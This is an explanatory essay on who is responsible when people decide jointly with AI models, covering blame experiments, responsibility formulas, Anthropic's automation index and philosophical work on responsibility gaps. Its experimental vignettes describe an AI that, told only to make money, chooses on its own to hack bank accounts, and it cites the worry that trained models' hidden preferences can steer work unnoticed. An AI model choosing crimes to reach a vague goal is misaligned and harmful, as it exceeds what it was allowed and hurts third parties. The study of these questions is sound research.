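In the loan stories, participants knew only that the team had failed. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, they instead read what the person and the AI had each done. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Other versions changed who chose the hacking, or had the AI give the instruction and a person carry it out. Participants rated the person's and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

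| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to make money by hacking; AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Person tells AI to make money; AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells person to make money by hacking; person does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells person to make money; person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

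When the AI chose the crime, people blamed it more than the user. This seems to contradict the loan studies, but the results are consistent if people blame whoever was free to choose, and tend to blame the human when they don't know who that was.

They still held humans to a stricter standard. A person who chose to hack banks after a vague instruction received a blame rating of 94, while an AI that did the same received 74. The difference was larger when both followed an explicit order to hack, with 87 for the person and 47 for the AI.

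The second row is the closest to cyborg-style work, because the person chooses what to do and the AI largely determines how. But the user in the story gives one instruction and never examines the plan. A cyborg would have seen the AI's proposal and could have objected, so observers would probably blame her more than this user. None of the five experiments included such a back-and-forth.

### Do people punish someone less for following an AI's advice?

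In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which people paid to punish real decisions, because ratings on a slider cost participants nothing. A decision-maker chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity, with each point worth four pence. Some had first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 Americans, who knew what the advice recommended and who had written it, could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

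| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment: human advice | Points spent on punishment: AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Punishers spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish decision-makers who had received no advice. They spent less on those who had received bad advice and more on those who had ignored good advice. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

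The participants did hold decision-makers slightly more responsible for following advice from an AI than from a person. On a scale from 0 (all responsibility on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser), selfish decision-makers who followed selfish advice averaged 35.7 when it came from an AI and 37.8 when it came from a person. This difference of about two points is in the same direction as in the loan studies but much smaller, and the researchers call it exploratory. They suggest that it may have been too small to be worth paying to act on, or that participants focused less on the adviser because they could punish only the decision-maker.

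The difference may have been smaller partly because everyone knew that the decision-maker had read the advice and then made the choice, so participants had less need to rely on assumptions about AI. Real punishment and a different kind of wrongdoing may also have mattered, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### Does handing a task to an AI make people less honest?

The results so far concern observers, but being able to share blame with a machine may also change how people behave. Leib and colleagues summarise experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people could lie for money, and lied more when they delegated the decision to an AI than when they decided for themselves. People who set a general goal for the AI, or chose the data to train it on, were less honest than people who had to write explicit rules. The suggested reason is that vague instructions leave people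 room to justify what happens.

The user in the second hacking story also gave a general goal. A user who asked only for money received a blame score of 50, compared with 87 for one who asked for hacking. So someone who wants a dishonest result has two reasons to be vague. She doesn't have to tell the machine to lie, and others may blame her less if it does. The experiments don't show that people plan this. Most may find it easier to ask for more profit than to write down a rule for cheating.

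Cyborg-style work might make this vagueness harder to keep up, because the person sees each draft and has to respond to it. It might also give her more chances to nudge the AI towards the answer she wants without asking for it. The experiments on honesty don't settle this, because they studied delegating decisions to an AI, which is closer to self-automation.

### Is the person a "moral crumple zone"?

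The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The doctor would be a moral crumple zone if a hospital gave her a faulty model and too little time to check its answers, and then treated a missed infection as her personal error.

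The loan studies give this idea some support. People leaned towards blaming the human when the partner was an AI, and Nyilasy and colleagues warn that this could turn employees into scapegoats. But the stories left out how much control the employee had. The studies therefore show whom people blame by default, but cannot show that people blame the employee more than the employee's control would justify.

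The third row of the hacking table is a better test of Elish's idea. The AI chose both the goal and the method, and participants still gave the user 49 out of 100 for blame, almost the same as when she had set the goal. Elish's idea would predict that the user would take considerable blame for something she had not chosen. But participants gave the AI 73, so the user did not protect it from blame.

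Another of these experiments added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored the results of its safety tests or failed to run them. People blamed the developer heavily. They blamed the user less than when no developer was mentioned, and the drop was significant when the AI had chosen the hacking. Users may get blame that would otherwise go to developers when nobody mentions the developers, or people may simply blame each party less when there are more of them. A further experiment weakens the first explanation. Its story had no developer, but when the researchers described the AI as two separate parts, blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28.

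The punishment experiment counts against the strongest version of the idea, because people did not pay more to punish someone who had followed an AI than someone who had followed a person. But none of these experiments included an organisation that stood to gain from the outcome, and Elish is largely concerned with how organisations and the public explain a failure afterwards. An employer that keeps only the final note has much more control over that explanation than a participant reading a complete story online.

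For the doctor, a lot could therefore depend on the record. Suppose she had dropped the right diagnosis because of the model's arguments. A review board that had only her two-line note would see the decision as hers, and she might sincerely remember the mistaken idea as her own. The transcript would show that the idea came from the model, but it might not excuse her much. In the punishment experiment, everyone knew when a decision-maker had followed bad advice, yet this reduced the punishment by only about a fifth.

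## Can each side's share of a decision be calculated?

A review board that trusts neither its own intuitions nor the doctor's memory might prefer to calculate the doctor's and the AI's shares of a decision. It could try three existing formulas for dividing responsibility or credit among contributors, which come from the study of causation, game theory and information theory. Each measures something different, so they can give different results for the same piece of work.

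### Would the outcome have changed?

Suppose a doctor and an AI system both flag a scan as suspicious, and the hospital recalls the patient for more tests. The patient turns out to be healthy and wants to know who caused the recall. Lawyers often start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If either flag is enough to trigger a recall, removing only one would not have prevented it. Neither flag passes the test, so it seems that nobody caused the recall.

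Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by asking how close an act came to making the difference:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

One measure of an act's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote could decide it, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who backed the winner has a responsibility of 1.

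| Hospital's rule | Changes needed before the doctor's flag decides the matter | Doctor's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag triggers a recall | 1 (the AI doesn't flag the scan) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both flags are needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The doctor and the AI did the same thing in both rows. Only the hospital's rule changed, and that change doubled the doctor's responsibility. This is reasonable, because under the stricter rule she could have prevented the recall by herself. But it means nobody can work out her responsibility from the two flags alone.

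The numbers also aren't shares, because they add up to 2 when both flags are needed. A board therefore couldn't use them to divide a compensation bill.

Even the official rule may not be enough to calculate each side's share. Suppose only the doctor's flag counts and the AI merely advises her. If she ignores the AI, its flag has a responsibility of 0 for the recall. If she would have missed the shadow without the AI's mark on the image, the recall depended on both flags, and each has a responsibility of 1. To tell which case applies, the board has to know what she would have done without the AI.

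The result can also depend on how much detail the model of events includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would break it. A simple model gives each throw a responsibility of 1/2. A model that includes the fact that Suzy's rock arrived first gives her throw 1 and Billy's 0. But Suzy's figure returns to 1/2 if the modeller excludes the case in which Billy throws and misses, on the grounds that he never misses.

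Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the responsibility a person could have expected to have, given what she believed before she acted. Suppose the doctor flagged the scan before the AI had read it, and thought there was an 80% chance that it would flag the scan too. Her blame for the recall would be:

either flag is enough: 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

both flags are needed: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

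A lawyer might argue that the board should instead use what she ought to have believed. The board cannot tell from either number whether she acted wrongly, because the definitions deliberately leave out her intentions and her other options. The responsibility formula fits people's intuitions fairly well. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that a version of it predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test.

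### How much did each add to success?

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a group's joint gain among its members. Unlike the responsibility formula, it always produces shares that add up to the total.

Suppose a decision is right 50% of the time with neither the person nor the AI, 70% with the person alone, 80% with the AI alone and 90% with both. Together they raise accuracy by 40 percentage points. Each side's share of this gain can be calculated by averaging how much that side adds when it joins the work first and how much it adds when it joins second.

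| Order | Person adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person joins first | 70 − 50 = 20 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| AI joins first | 90 − 80 = 10 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

Alone, the person would gain 20 points and the AI would gain 30. Together they gain 40, which is 10 less than the sum, because their abilities partly overlap. The Shapley value splits this overlap evenly, taking five points from each, so the person gets credit for 15 points and the AI for 25.

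The split depends on the success rate assumed when neither the person nor the AI takes part. A rate of 50% makes sense if the alternative is tossing a coin over a yes-or-no question, but if nobody would make a diagnosis, the rate is 0%. Starting from 0%, the person gets (70 + 10) / 2 = 40 points and the AI gets (80 + 20) / 2 = 50. The AI's share therefore falls from 62.5% to about 56%, although neither has become better or worse.

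The kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues supplies real numbers. The success rates were 37.2% for doctors alone, 77.1% for GPT-5 alone and 57.5% for both. With no doctor and no model there would be no diagnosis, so the starting point is zero:

doctors: (37.2 + (57.5 − 77.1)) / 2 = 8.8 points

GPT-5: (77.1 + (57.5 − 37.2)) / 2 = 48.7 points

This calculation gives GPT-5 about 85% of the credit for the correct diagnoses. Adding the doctors lowered GPT-5's accuracy by almost 20 points, but they still get a little credit because they could diagnose some cases without it.

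But the doctors made every final decision in that trial. When they kept a wrong diagnosis despite GPT-5's correct one, it would be odd to say that GPT-5 was mostly responsible. The Shapley value divides credit for average success and doesn't measure who decided. A doctor who overruled the AI in a fifth of cases, and was right in exactly half of them, would add nothing to its accuracy, even though she determined the outcome in all of those cases.

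### How well does the AI's output predict the final choice?

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure influence regardless of whether the decisions were good. They object that Chockler and Halpern's formula applies to one known set of past actions, whereas a designer wants to know how much a person will contribute on average over many future cases. They also doubt that the formula can divide responsibility when the person's work and the machine's depend on each other.

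Their measure uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. The person's responsibility is the share of uncertainty about the final choice that remains once the AI's output is known:

person's responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final choice, Y is the AI's output, and H stands for entropy. (In the general version, Y also includes the information the AI collected and its analysis.) Suppose the AI recommends treatment for half of the patients, and the doctor follows its recommendation 90% of the time, whichever way it goes. Her final choices are also evenly split, so H(Z) is 1. The uncertainty that remains is:

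H(Z | Y) = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

| How often the doctor follows the AI | Her responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

At 50%, the AI's recommendation is useless for predicting what she will do, so she gets full responsibility.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that picks out targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. They find that the operator's responsibility is often low, even though she can always overrule the machine. If the machine is much better at recognising targets, a sensible operator will nearly always follow it, so its output will predict almost everything she does. They conclude that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" are misleading, since they can't guarantee that the human makes much difference. This warning is useful and doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

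The formula has serious problems, though, as a measure of one person's contribution. A doctor who never looks at the patient's file and overrules the AI whenever a ten-sided die lands on 1 would follow it 90% of the time and score 0.47. A colleague who studies every file for ten minutes and agrees with the AI 99% of the time would score 0.08. If the colleague agreed every time, she would score 0, even though she would have caught a bad recommendation if there had been one. Douer and Meyer's own examples exclude the doctor with the die because they assume a rational operator, but anyone applying the formula to a hospital's records would have no way to exclude her.

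The formula can also count agreement as influence. Suppose a doctor never sees the AI's output. She and the AI are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of the patients need treatment. They will agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases because both are usually right. The formula then gives her a responsibility of about 0.45, even though she made every decision by herself.

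The measure also requires a stable way of working and enough observations to estimate the probabilities. A doctor who follows the AI 98% of the time has a responsibility score of 0.14, about three-quarters higher than the 0.08 for a doctor who follows it 99% of the time. A hospital that updates its model every few months might never collect enough cases to tell these two doctors apart. A follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), describes itself as "clearly an initial step" towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

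### Why do the calculations fail on a real conversation?

In these examples, the doctor and the AI each give an answer that an observer can record. The doctor with the feverish patient instead had a conversation with the model, whose question reminded her of the pulled tooth.

To apply Chockler and Halpern's formula, the board would need to know whether she would have remembered the tooth without the question. If she wouldn't have, and the diagnosis depended on her remembering it, the question has a responsibility of 1. If she would have remembered it a minute later, a simple model gives the question a responsibility of 1/2. The formula assumes that everything relevant about how events depend on each other is known, but the board is still trying to find that out.

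Calculating the Shapley value requires a success rate for the doctor alone and one for the model alone. The doctor could have worked through the case with her usual reference books, so her rate is at least imaginable. It is harder to imagine the model working alone, because all its information about the patient came from what she typed. Giving it the hospital's raw records would test how well it interprets records, not what it contributed to this conversation.

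Dividing the conversation into smaller pieces makes the calculation harder. If the board treated each of 20 messages as a separate contributor, the Shapley value would require a success rate for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations of messages. Many of these combinations would make no sense, such as those that include a reply but not the question it answers.

Douer and Meyer's measure is difficult to apply here because it is unclear which of the model's replies should count as its output. Suppose that, over many such conversations about a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model's first reply matches the doctor's final decision 60% of the time and its last reply matches it 99% of the time. If both diagnoses are equally common, the doctor's responsibility is 0.97 measured against the first reply and 0.08 measured against the last. The last reply matches her decision so often partly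 because it contains her own corrections. A board could choose either number and would find no reason in the conversations to prefer one.

More recent work uses richer causal models but has the same difficulty. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) represents joint work as a set of equations, one for each event, and background conditions that the equations don't explain. It uses two kinds of counterfactual to work out what would have happened otherwise. An interventional counterfactual changes one event and leaves everything before it unchanged. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the equations intact and identifies which background conditions would have had to differ for the event not to occur.

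The two can give opposite answers about the pulled tooth. If someone had deleted the model's question and changed nothing else, the doctor might never have mentioned the tooth and might have missed the diagnosis. But perhaps the model would have left out the question only if she had already mentioned the dentist in her first message, in which case she would have reached the diagnosis without the question. Both answers depend on an equation for how this doctor responds to prompts, which nobody has.

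Researchers could calculate part of each side's share, because they can rerun a model. They could delete the mention of the tooth from the transcript, generate the next reply a hundred times and count how often the model still listed a heart-valve infection first. They couldn't do the same test on the doctor, because she won't forget the tooth now that she has remembered it.

### What would supply the missing answer?

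A judgement recorded before the expert consults the AI would provide some of the information needed to calculate each side's share. If the doctor had written down "tuberculosis 60%, heart-valve infection 15%" before opening the model, and finished at 70% for heart-valve infection, the board would know that her estimate for the infection rose by 55 percentage points during the conversation. The board could get the model's independent view by giving the same facts to a new session.

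This is much better than relying on her memory. But as in the trials with doctors, a second look alone might have changed her mind, and she might have put less effort into an answer she knew she could revise.

Randomised access to the AI deals with both problems, at the price of describing only groups of cases. Suppose a hospital gives the model to a random half of its doctors, who are right 90% of the time with it, while the other half are right 70% of the time. Out of 100 cases with the model, 90 end well. At least 20 of those would have gone wrong without it, since only 70 in 100 would have ended well. At most 30 would have, since only 30 in 100 go wrong without it. So if a doctor used the model and was right, the chance that she needed it lies between:

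20 / 90 ≈ 22% and 30 / 90 ≈ 33%

The lower figure applies if the model never turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the higher if it caused every wrong answer in its group. The board would have an estimate for cases of this kind, but it wouldn't know whether this doctor would have remembered the tooth.

### What does it mean that Claude "leads" 26% of the work?

Anthropic uses a scheme, the R&D Automation Index, that avoids the missing comparison by grading how people and AI share the work. It introduced the index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to show the public how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs.

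The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, Claude "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous.

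Claude led 26% of the work, but that doesn't mean it made 26% of the decisions. A person still wrote the prompts for that work and could have rejected the results, and Claude may have made many of the choices that mattered in the rest. More than 64% of the work falls under "collaborates", the level closest to cyborg-style collaboration, and the index doesn't divide that work between the person and Claude.

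Such a calculation also can't show how much would have been done without Claude. According to Anthropic, 27% of the work its employees did with Claude consisted of tasks that would not otherwise have been done, such as building optional tools. These tasks have no result from a person working alone to compare with.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, addresses the counterfactual question more directly by estimating how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that progress was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Because the estimate compares two periods and doesn't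 come from a randomised trial, other changes at the company could account for some of the difference. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Another weakness of the index is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. These records may describe an AI agent's work in detail but omit the corridor conversation in which a researcher had the idea. The model may also misjudge how closely a person directed the work. If 70% of the work was really collaboration and the model rated a tenth of those tasks one level too high, that error alone would add seven percentage points to the share that Claude "leads". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D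 work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such measurements. They could test the ratings by having people grade a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's grades.

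## Is a person morally responsible for a decision made jointly with an AI?

Two people who push a car off a cliff together can both be fully responsible for the damage. So a review board can ask whether the doctor is morally responsible for a decision she made with a model without first calculating shares. It needs to know whether she had enough control over what she did and knew enough about what she was doing, the two conditions philosophers usually give for responsibility. In the loan experiments, people held the human more responsible when her partner was an AI, but that doesn't show she actually was more responsible.

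To see how the conditions apply, suppose the model's replies had led the doctor to stop suspecting a heart-valve infection and go back to a diagnosis of tuberculosis. She ordered no blood cultures, the patient got the wrong drugs, and the infection destroyed a valve.

### How far does the doctor meet the two conditions?

She had a good deal of control, since she could have rejected any reply, ordered the blood cultures anyway, phoned a colleague or closed the program. The model's replies may have put some pressure on her, as GPT-4's did on the consultants who questioned its answers. But patients expect a doctor to withstand a persuasive drug salesman, and they can expect her to withstand a persuasive model too. Pressure might reduce her blame without removing it. She had much less control over possibilities that never came up. If she hadn't thought of the heart valve and the model hadn't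 mentioned it, she could hardly have chosen to investigate it.

The knowledge condition is harder to apply. She didn't know the diagnosis was wrong, but ignorance excuses people only when nobody could reasonably have expected them to know better. Nobody could expect her to know how the model computes its replies, but she should know that it can sound confident when it is wrong and may repeat her own suspicions back to her. If the hospital gave her the model without telling her this, the hospital is partly at fault. But she already knew that blood cultures help detect an infected valve. Her main mistake was skipping that obvious test, and she would be just as blameworthy if a colleague had talked her out of it.

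Suppose she did order the cultures, they came back negative, and a heart scan was unclear. The model is usually better than she is at such cases, but this time it was wrong. She did what a careful doctor would do, and the patient still lost a valve.

### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. With ordinary machines, the operator is responsible as long as the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But no manual can fully describe a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody else had enough control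 over the lift to be responsible for it.

One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. He rejects what he calls the "trivial solution" of having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because hospitals would use the system where no expert is available. The doctor in the running example is such an expert, so her case seems to leave no gap.

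However, Matthias adds that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone was right about twice as often as doctors without AI. A doctor so much less accurate than the model may be unable to tell its good advice from its bad by reading it.

How far this excuses her depends on whether she can check the conclusion another way. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order a test for it. A responsibility gap is more plausible when she must judge something no test will settle, such as whether a frail patient would survive an operation.

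Matthias's argument also fits language models imperfectly. He is most concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them and must make mistakes to learn. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed during a conversation, so a hospital can test the same version beforehand. Matthias says that statistics about a machine's performance don't answer the question of responsibility, because they don't guarantee that it will work this time. But surgeons choose operations with known failure rates, and patients still hold them responsible for the choice. A doctor who knows a model's error rate knows what risk she is taking, which is a large part of what the knowledge condition requires.

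### Was the model part of her mind?

If the model were part of the doctor's own mind, there would be no gap between them. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that objects outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. They cite research on Tetris, in which players often rotate falling shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers argue that we would call this process thinking if it happened in a player's head, so we should also call it thinking when it happens on a screen.

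Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs, a step Gertler calls more contentious. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down facts in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address, whereas Inga remembers it. They say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address. Clark now applies the idea to AI. In an interview quoted by Downes, he says he expects us to "routinely extend our minds" with more personalised AI, and that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

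Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. The doctor's model has some of them at most.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The doctor's model |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | Only if she uses it for most patients |
| The information is easily available | Yes | Usually, unless the service fails |
| He automatically endorses what he finds | Yes | No, she accepts some points and rejects others |
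| He consciously endorsed the information in the past | Yes | No, much of it is new to her |

New Scientist reports that Clark himself worries about the second feature, since people who rely on generative AI will be vulnerable if it becomes unavailable.

The third feature is the biggest problem with using this test to settle responsibility. A doctor who accepts whatever the model produces treats it much as Otto treats his notebook, but accepting a machine's output without enough checking is automation bias, which is how oversight fails. By this test, self-automators would have a better claim than cyborgs to call the decision their own, even though cyborgs put more of their own judgement into it.

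Perhaps automatic endorsement isn't necessary. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* imagines Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always correct. It would be odd to conclude that his memory is not part of his mind. But Clark and Chalmers also have doubts about the fourth feature, and if neither is necessary, little would separate the model from a reference book the doctor keeps on her desk.

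Even if the model were part of the doctor's mind, she wouldn't necessarily be to blame for the lost valve. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote down the wrong street and walks to the wrong place. The mistaken belief is his own, but whether he deserves blame for it depends on how careful he was. The review board would likewise have to consider what the doctor could control and what she should have known.

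*Extended Cognition and the Internet* suggests that the extended mind could also work in reverse, with a machine's thinking extending into a human. A doctor who pasted in the patient's history and fetched whatever test results the model's output called for would then serve the machine as a notebook serves a person. A close connection between doctor and model therefore can't by itself show which of them is in charge.

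The Tetris argument fits the doctor's conversation better than the notebook argument does, because it is about a process rather than stored beliefs. If the doctor had asked herself about recent procedures, the question would clearly have been part of her thinking. But a Tetris player already knows what she wants to find out when she presses the button, while the model's question changed what the doctor was looking for. *Generative midtended cognition* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places generative AI somewhere between a person's intentions and the tools that extend her mind. For example, a writer who accepts a suggested ending to her sentence may not have intended to say it until she read it.

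### Is it enough that she supervised the model?

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) treats the machine as a partner that works under human authority. He compares it to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but the adult is responsible because he started it, supervises it and would step in if necessary. Similarly, a self-driving car may do nearly all the driving, but a person chooses the destination and someone can take over, stop the car or update its software.

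He also points out that unpredictability doesn't excuse people by itself. Someone who chooses to use equipment knowing that it is dangerous and behaves at random can be responsible for the harm it causes. This is a good objection to Matthias, who infers too quickly that nobody is responsible for a machine's behaviour if nobody could predict it.

To decide who is responsible, Nyholm asks who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works. The doctor supervises the conversation with the model and can stop it. The company shaped how the model replies and understands it better than she does. The hospital could notice a pattern of errors across hundreds of patients that she would never see in her own. It makes sense to hold her responsible for how she handled this patient, and the company and the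 hospital for faults that only they could have found.

One weakness of the comparison with the child is that the adult presumably understands the robbery better than the child does, while a model may know more medicine than the doctor. If she can stop the model at any time but can't recognise when she should, she has authority over it but little control. Nyholm accepts that gaps could arise if people lost control of their machines, but he describes machines that people can't stop, not machines whose mistakes they can't recognise.

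### Can the person be the only one steering?

*Cyborgism* (NicholasKees and janus, 2023), a proposal for alignment research, makes a stronger claim about human control. It proposes that researchers use language models to extend their own thinking rather than hand the research to autonomous agents. Both human and artificial thought go into the result, but NicholasKees and janus say the human is "the only one steering". Their main example is Loom, a program that generates several continuations of a text and displays them as branches of a tree. The researcher chooses a promising branch, cuts off the others and can generate new text from any point.

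They write mainly about base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They think such a model has no goals of its own and can continue a document in almost any direction, so the human has to supply the goals. They warn that further training makes models more goal-directed, and that an AI's hidden preferences can then influence the work without the user understanding how. The doctor uses a chatbot, which has had this further training, so their argument gives her a reason to doubt that she alone was steering.

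Even with a base model, control is a matter of degree. A researcher who picks one of ten branches at each of 20 points is choosing among 10²⁰ possible texts, which gives her a great deal of influence. But if none of the branches contains the idea she needs, she has to think of it and type it herself.

One reader objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control over the cyborg they become part of. A defender of the proposal agreed that answering this was critical, because the purpose was to keep the human fully in control, but asked whether cyborgs were any worse than other systems that include a human. The reply is reasonable, since it is also hard to say how much control a manager has over a large department, but the problem matters more for cyborgism because its case for safety depends on human control. The proposal lists a clearer definition of agency as future work,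 and notes that without one researchers might build systems in which the human is not the source of agency.

Another reader, who liked the proposal, thought "the human is doing the steering" captured something important but was not always true, because the model's steps also steer. The doctor's case supports this. She chose how to respond to the question about recent procedures, but the question had already turned her attention to something she hadn't been considering.

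### What if many people contributed?

Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. The doctor's decision also had many contributors, including the company that trained the model, the managers who bought it and whoever decided how long she could spend with each patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology can make it even harder to identify who is responsible.

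*AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* points out that actions that are right in themselves can combine to produce a wrong result. The doctor might describe the fever accurately, the model might list tuberculosis first because it fits her description, and the hospital might set a visit length that suits most patients. Together these could still lead to a missed infection. The paper therefore recommends judging the design of the collaboration as well as each action, especially whether each party monitors what the other does.

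Thompson argued that officials can still be responsible, and that each should be judged by what they contributed and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Other people's contributions aren't much of an excuse, as the example of the two people with the car shows.

Another possibility is to hold the group itself responsible. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups are moral agents, and that their responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members. This could fill a gap when a company causes serious harm but no employee did enough wrong to account for it.

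The doctor and her model are a poor candidate for such a group. A company's aims and procedures last while employees come and go, but the doctor and the model worked together for twenty minutes. Blaming the pair would also give the patient nobody new to turn to, since only the doctor could apologise or decide to do better next time. The hospital is a much better candidate because it can change its procedures and compensate the patient.

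List has also compared AI systems with group agents. According to Da Silva's *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022), List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or an agreement transferred liability to someone who could fill the gap. Da Silva argues that requiring AI to be moral is too strict, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI's quality. He adds that an agreement can fill a gap only if there are already good reasons to hold the group responsible. If he is right, the hospital is responsible because of its role in the patient's care, not because of the contract it signed.

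### Did anyone have meaningful control?

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", largely with autonomous weapons in mind. The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it may do and why others might rightly hold that person responsible for it.

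Tracking is useful for cyborg-style work because it applies to the joint result, without first separating the contributions. Researchers could give similar doctors two versions of a case that differ in one important fact, such as whether the patient recently had a tooth out, and let each doctor discuss it with the model. The diagnoses should change with that fact, but not merely because a doctor typed her own suspicion first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's supposedly independent list was far more likely to include all of a doctor's diagnoses when the model had already seen them. The model was responding partly to the doctor's opinion, when it should have responded only to the patient's condition.

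The tracing condition is harder to meet in a conversation like the doctor's, because the developers and the doctor each have only part of the necessary knowledge. The developers know the model's general weaknesses but don't know the patient. The doctor knows the patient and accepts that she must answer for the diagnosis, but she may not know that the model tends to repeat her ideas. She doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics to meet the condition. She could plausibly meet it if the hospital taught her when the model usually fails and gave her enough time to act on that knowledge.

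### Can someone take responsibility anyway?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He distinguishes several forms of responsibility, including having to justify an action and deserving blame for it, and a person can have one without the other. The doctor who ordered every sensible test may not deserve blame for the lost valve, but the patient can still ask her to explain why she abandoned the correct diagnosis.

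This removes much of the problem, though not for everyone. Matthias begins by mentioning both the idea that responsibility means being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs and the idea that it means being a proper target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate about AI repeats an older one about how much these attitudes matter. People who think responsibility is mainly about explanation will find few gaps in the doctor's case, because she can explain herself, while those who think it requires someone the patient can rightly resent will find more.

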